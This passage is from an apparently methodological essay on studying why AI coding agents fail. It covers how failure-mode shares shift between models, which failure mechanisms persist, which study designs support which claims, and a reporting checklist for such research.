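The percentages in a failure analysis are likely to go out of date first. Suppose an agent fails 200 tasks, 120 because of faulty logic and 80 because it missed a requirement. Its successor fails only 50, 20 because of faulty logic and 30 because of missed requirements. Missed requirements have fallen by more than half, but their share of failures has risen from 40% to 60%. A ranking of failure modes may outlast the exact percentages, but it can reverse, as it does here, even when every type of failure has become less common. The apparent shift away from localisation failures on SWE-bench Verified is even harder to interpret, because the labelling rules changed along with the models.

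Failure mechanisms probably last longer, especially when they depend more on the agent's situation than on a weakness of the model. We can learn little about a current model from GPT-4's 28 syntax errors in the Django run. But if an issue leaves out a requirement that the tests enforce, even an excellent agent has to guess. Silent commands fall in between, since they can still mislead an agent, but a more careful model can learn to check what they did. A mechanism can also persist but become rare.

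Roy Chowdhury and colleagues offer some evidence that failure patterns carry over to other agents and tasks. They analysed around 10,000 trajectories from seven models on four benchmarks, which cover areas such as customer service, calling software functions and household tasks in a simulated environment. They sorted the failures into problems with planning and acting, with monitoring progress, and with judging the outcome. They report that certain patterns recur across benchmarks and model families.

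This fits what other researchers have found in coding agents, which often misread their own test results. But none of the four benchmarks is about software engineering, and some of the models are small, such as the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, so it is still a prediction that the finding extends to current coding agents. The categories are also so broad that it would be surprising if monitoring failures appeared on only one benchmark, since almost any long task gives an agent a chance to lose track of its progress.

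Narrower explanations are more useful when they hold, but they hold less often. Most of the specific explanations that Huang and colleagues tested on new tasks did not meet their standard for general behaviour. This is a good reason to aim for Wieringa and Daneva's middle range. "Agents fail to monitor progress" is too vague to guide a repair, and "this agent forgets to save reports made from spreadsheets" may never apply again. "Agents build on commands that failed silently" is specific enough to guide a change to the tools and general enough to test on a new model.

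If the tasks and codebook were published, researchers can test an old finding without repeating the whole study. They can run a newer agent on a few dozen of the original tasks, plus some new ones in case the model has memorised the originals, and see whether the failure still appears.

### Matching the claim to the design

The table gives the least demanding design that would support each type of claim. All the designs assume that the researchers have checked the benchmark's verdicts.

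| Claim | Minimum design | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| This failure occurs | One run with a complete record | The agent's own summary of the run |
| It makes up a given share of failures | A random sample from a defined set of failed runs, with written definitions and a measured labelling error | A dozen striking examples |
| It is more common in one agent than in another | Both agents on the same tasks, several runs each, and one labelling procedure checked for each agent | Percentages from two different papers |
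| It happens because of this | A change to the suspected cause alone, compared with unchanged reruns | An annotator's opinion about the cause |
| It happens elsewhere too | A prediction with stated conditions, tested on new projects or agents where those conditions hold and where they don't | More runs on the same benchmark |

Claiming that a failure is equally common in another setting requires a new random sample from that setting, as well as a mechanism for the failure.

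### What to report

Two sets of published guidance cover much of what readers need to judge such claims. The ACM SIGSOFT Empirical Standards, led by Paul Ralph, set out what reviewers should expect from each research method in software engineering. Sebastian Baltes and colleagues published guidelines in 2025 for studies that involve language models. This checklist combines their main points with details specific to failure analysis.

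- State the type of claim, and the population or conditions it covers.
- Explain how you selected the runs, with the number left after each stage and the reasons for dropping the rest.
- Give the exact model version, its settings and the dates of the runs.
- Describe the scaffold as well as the model, including its version, prompts, tools, and limits on steps, time and money.
- Say where language models helped with the research itself, for example by extracting episodes or drafting labels, and publish those prompts too.
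- Have people label a random subset without seeing the model's labels, and report agreement for each category before any discussion.
- Give every percentage a denominator, and say whether it counts runs, tasks or labels.
- Include at least one open-weight model if you run the agents yourself, so that other researchers can repeat the work after a company retires its commercial models.
- For a case study, explain why you chose the case, describe its context, and connect each conclusion to the record.
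- Publish the trajectories, patches, test output, codebook and labels, or explain what prevents you from doing so.
- Name a setting in which you would expect the finding not to hold.
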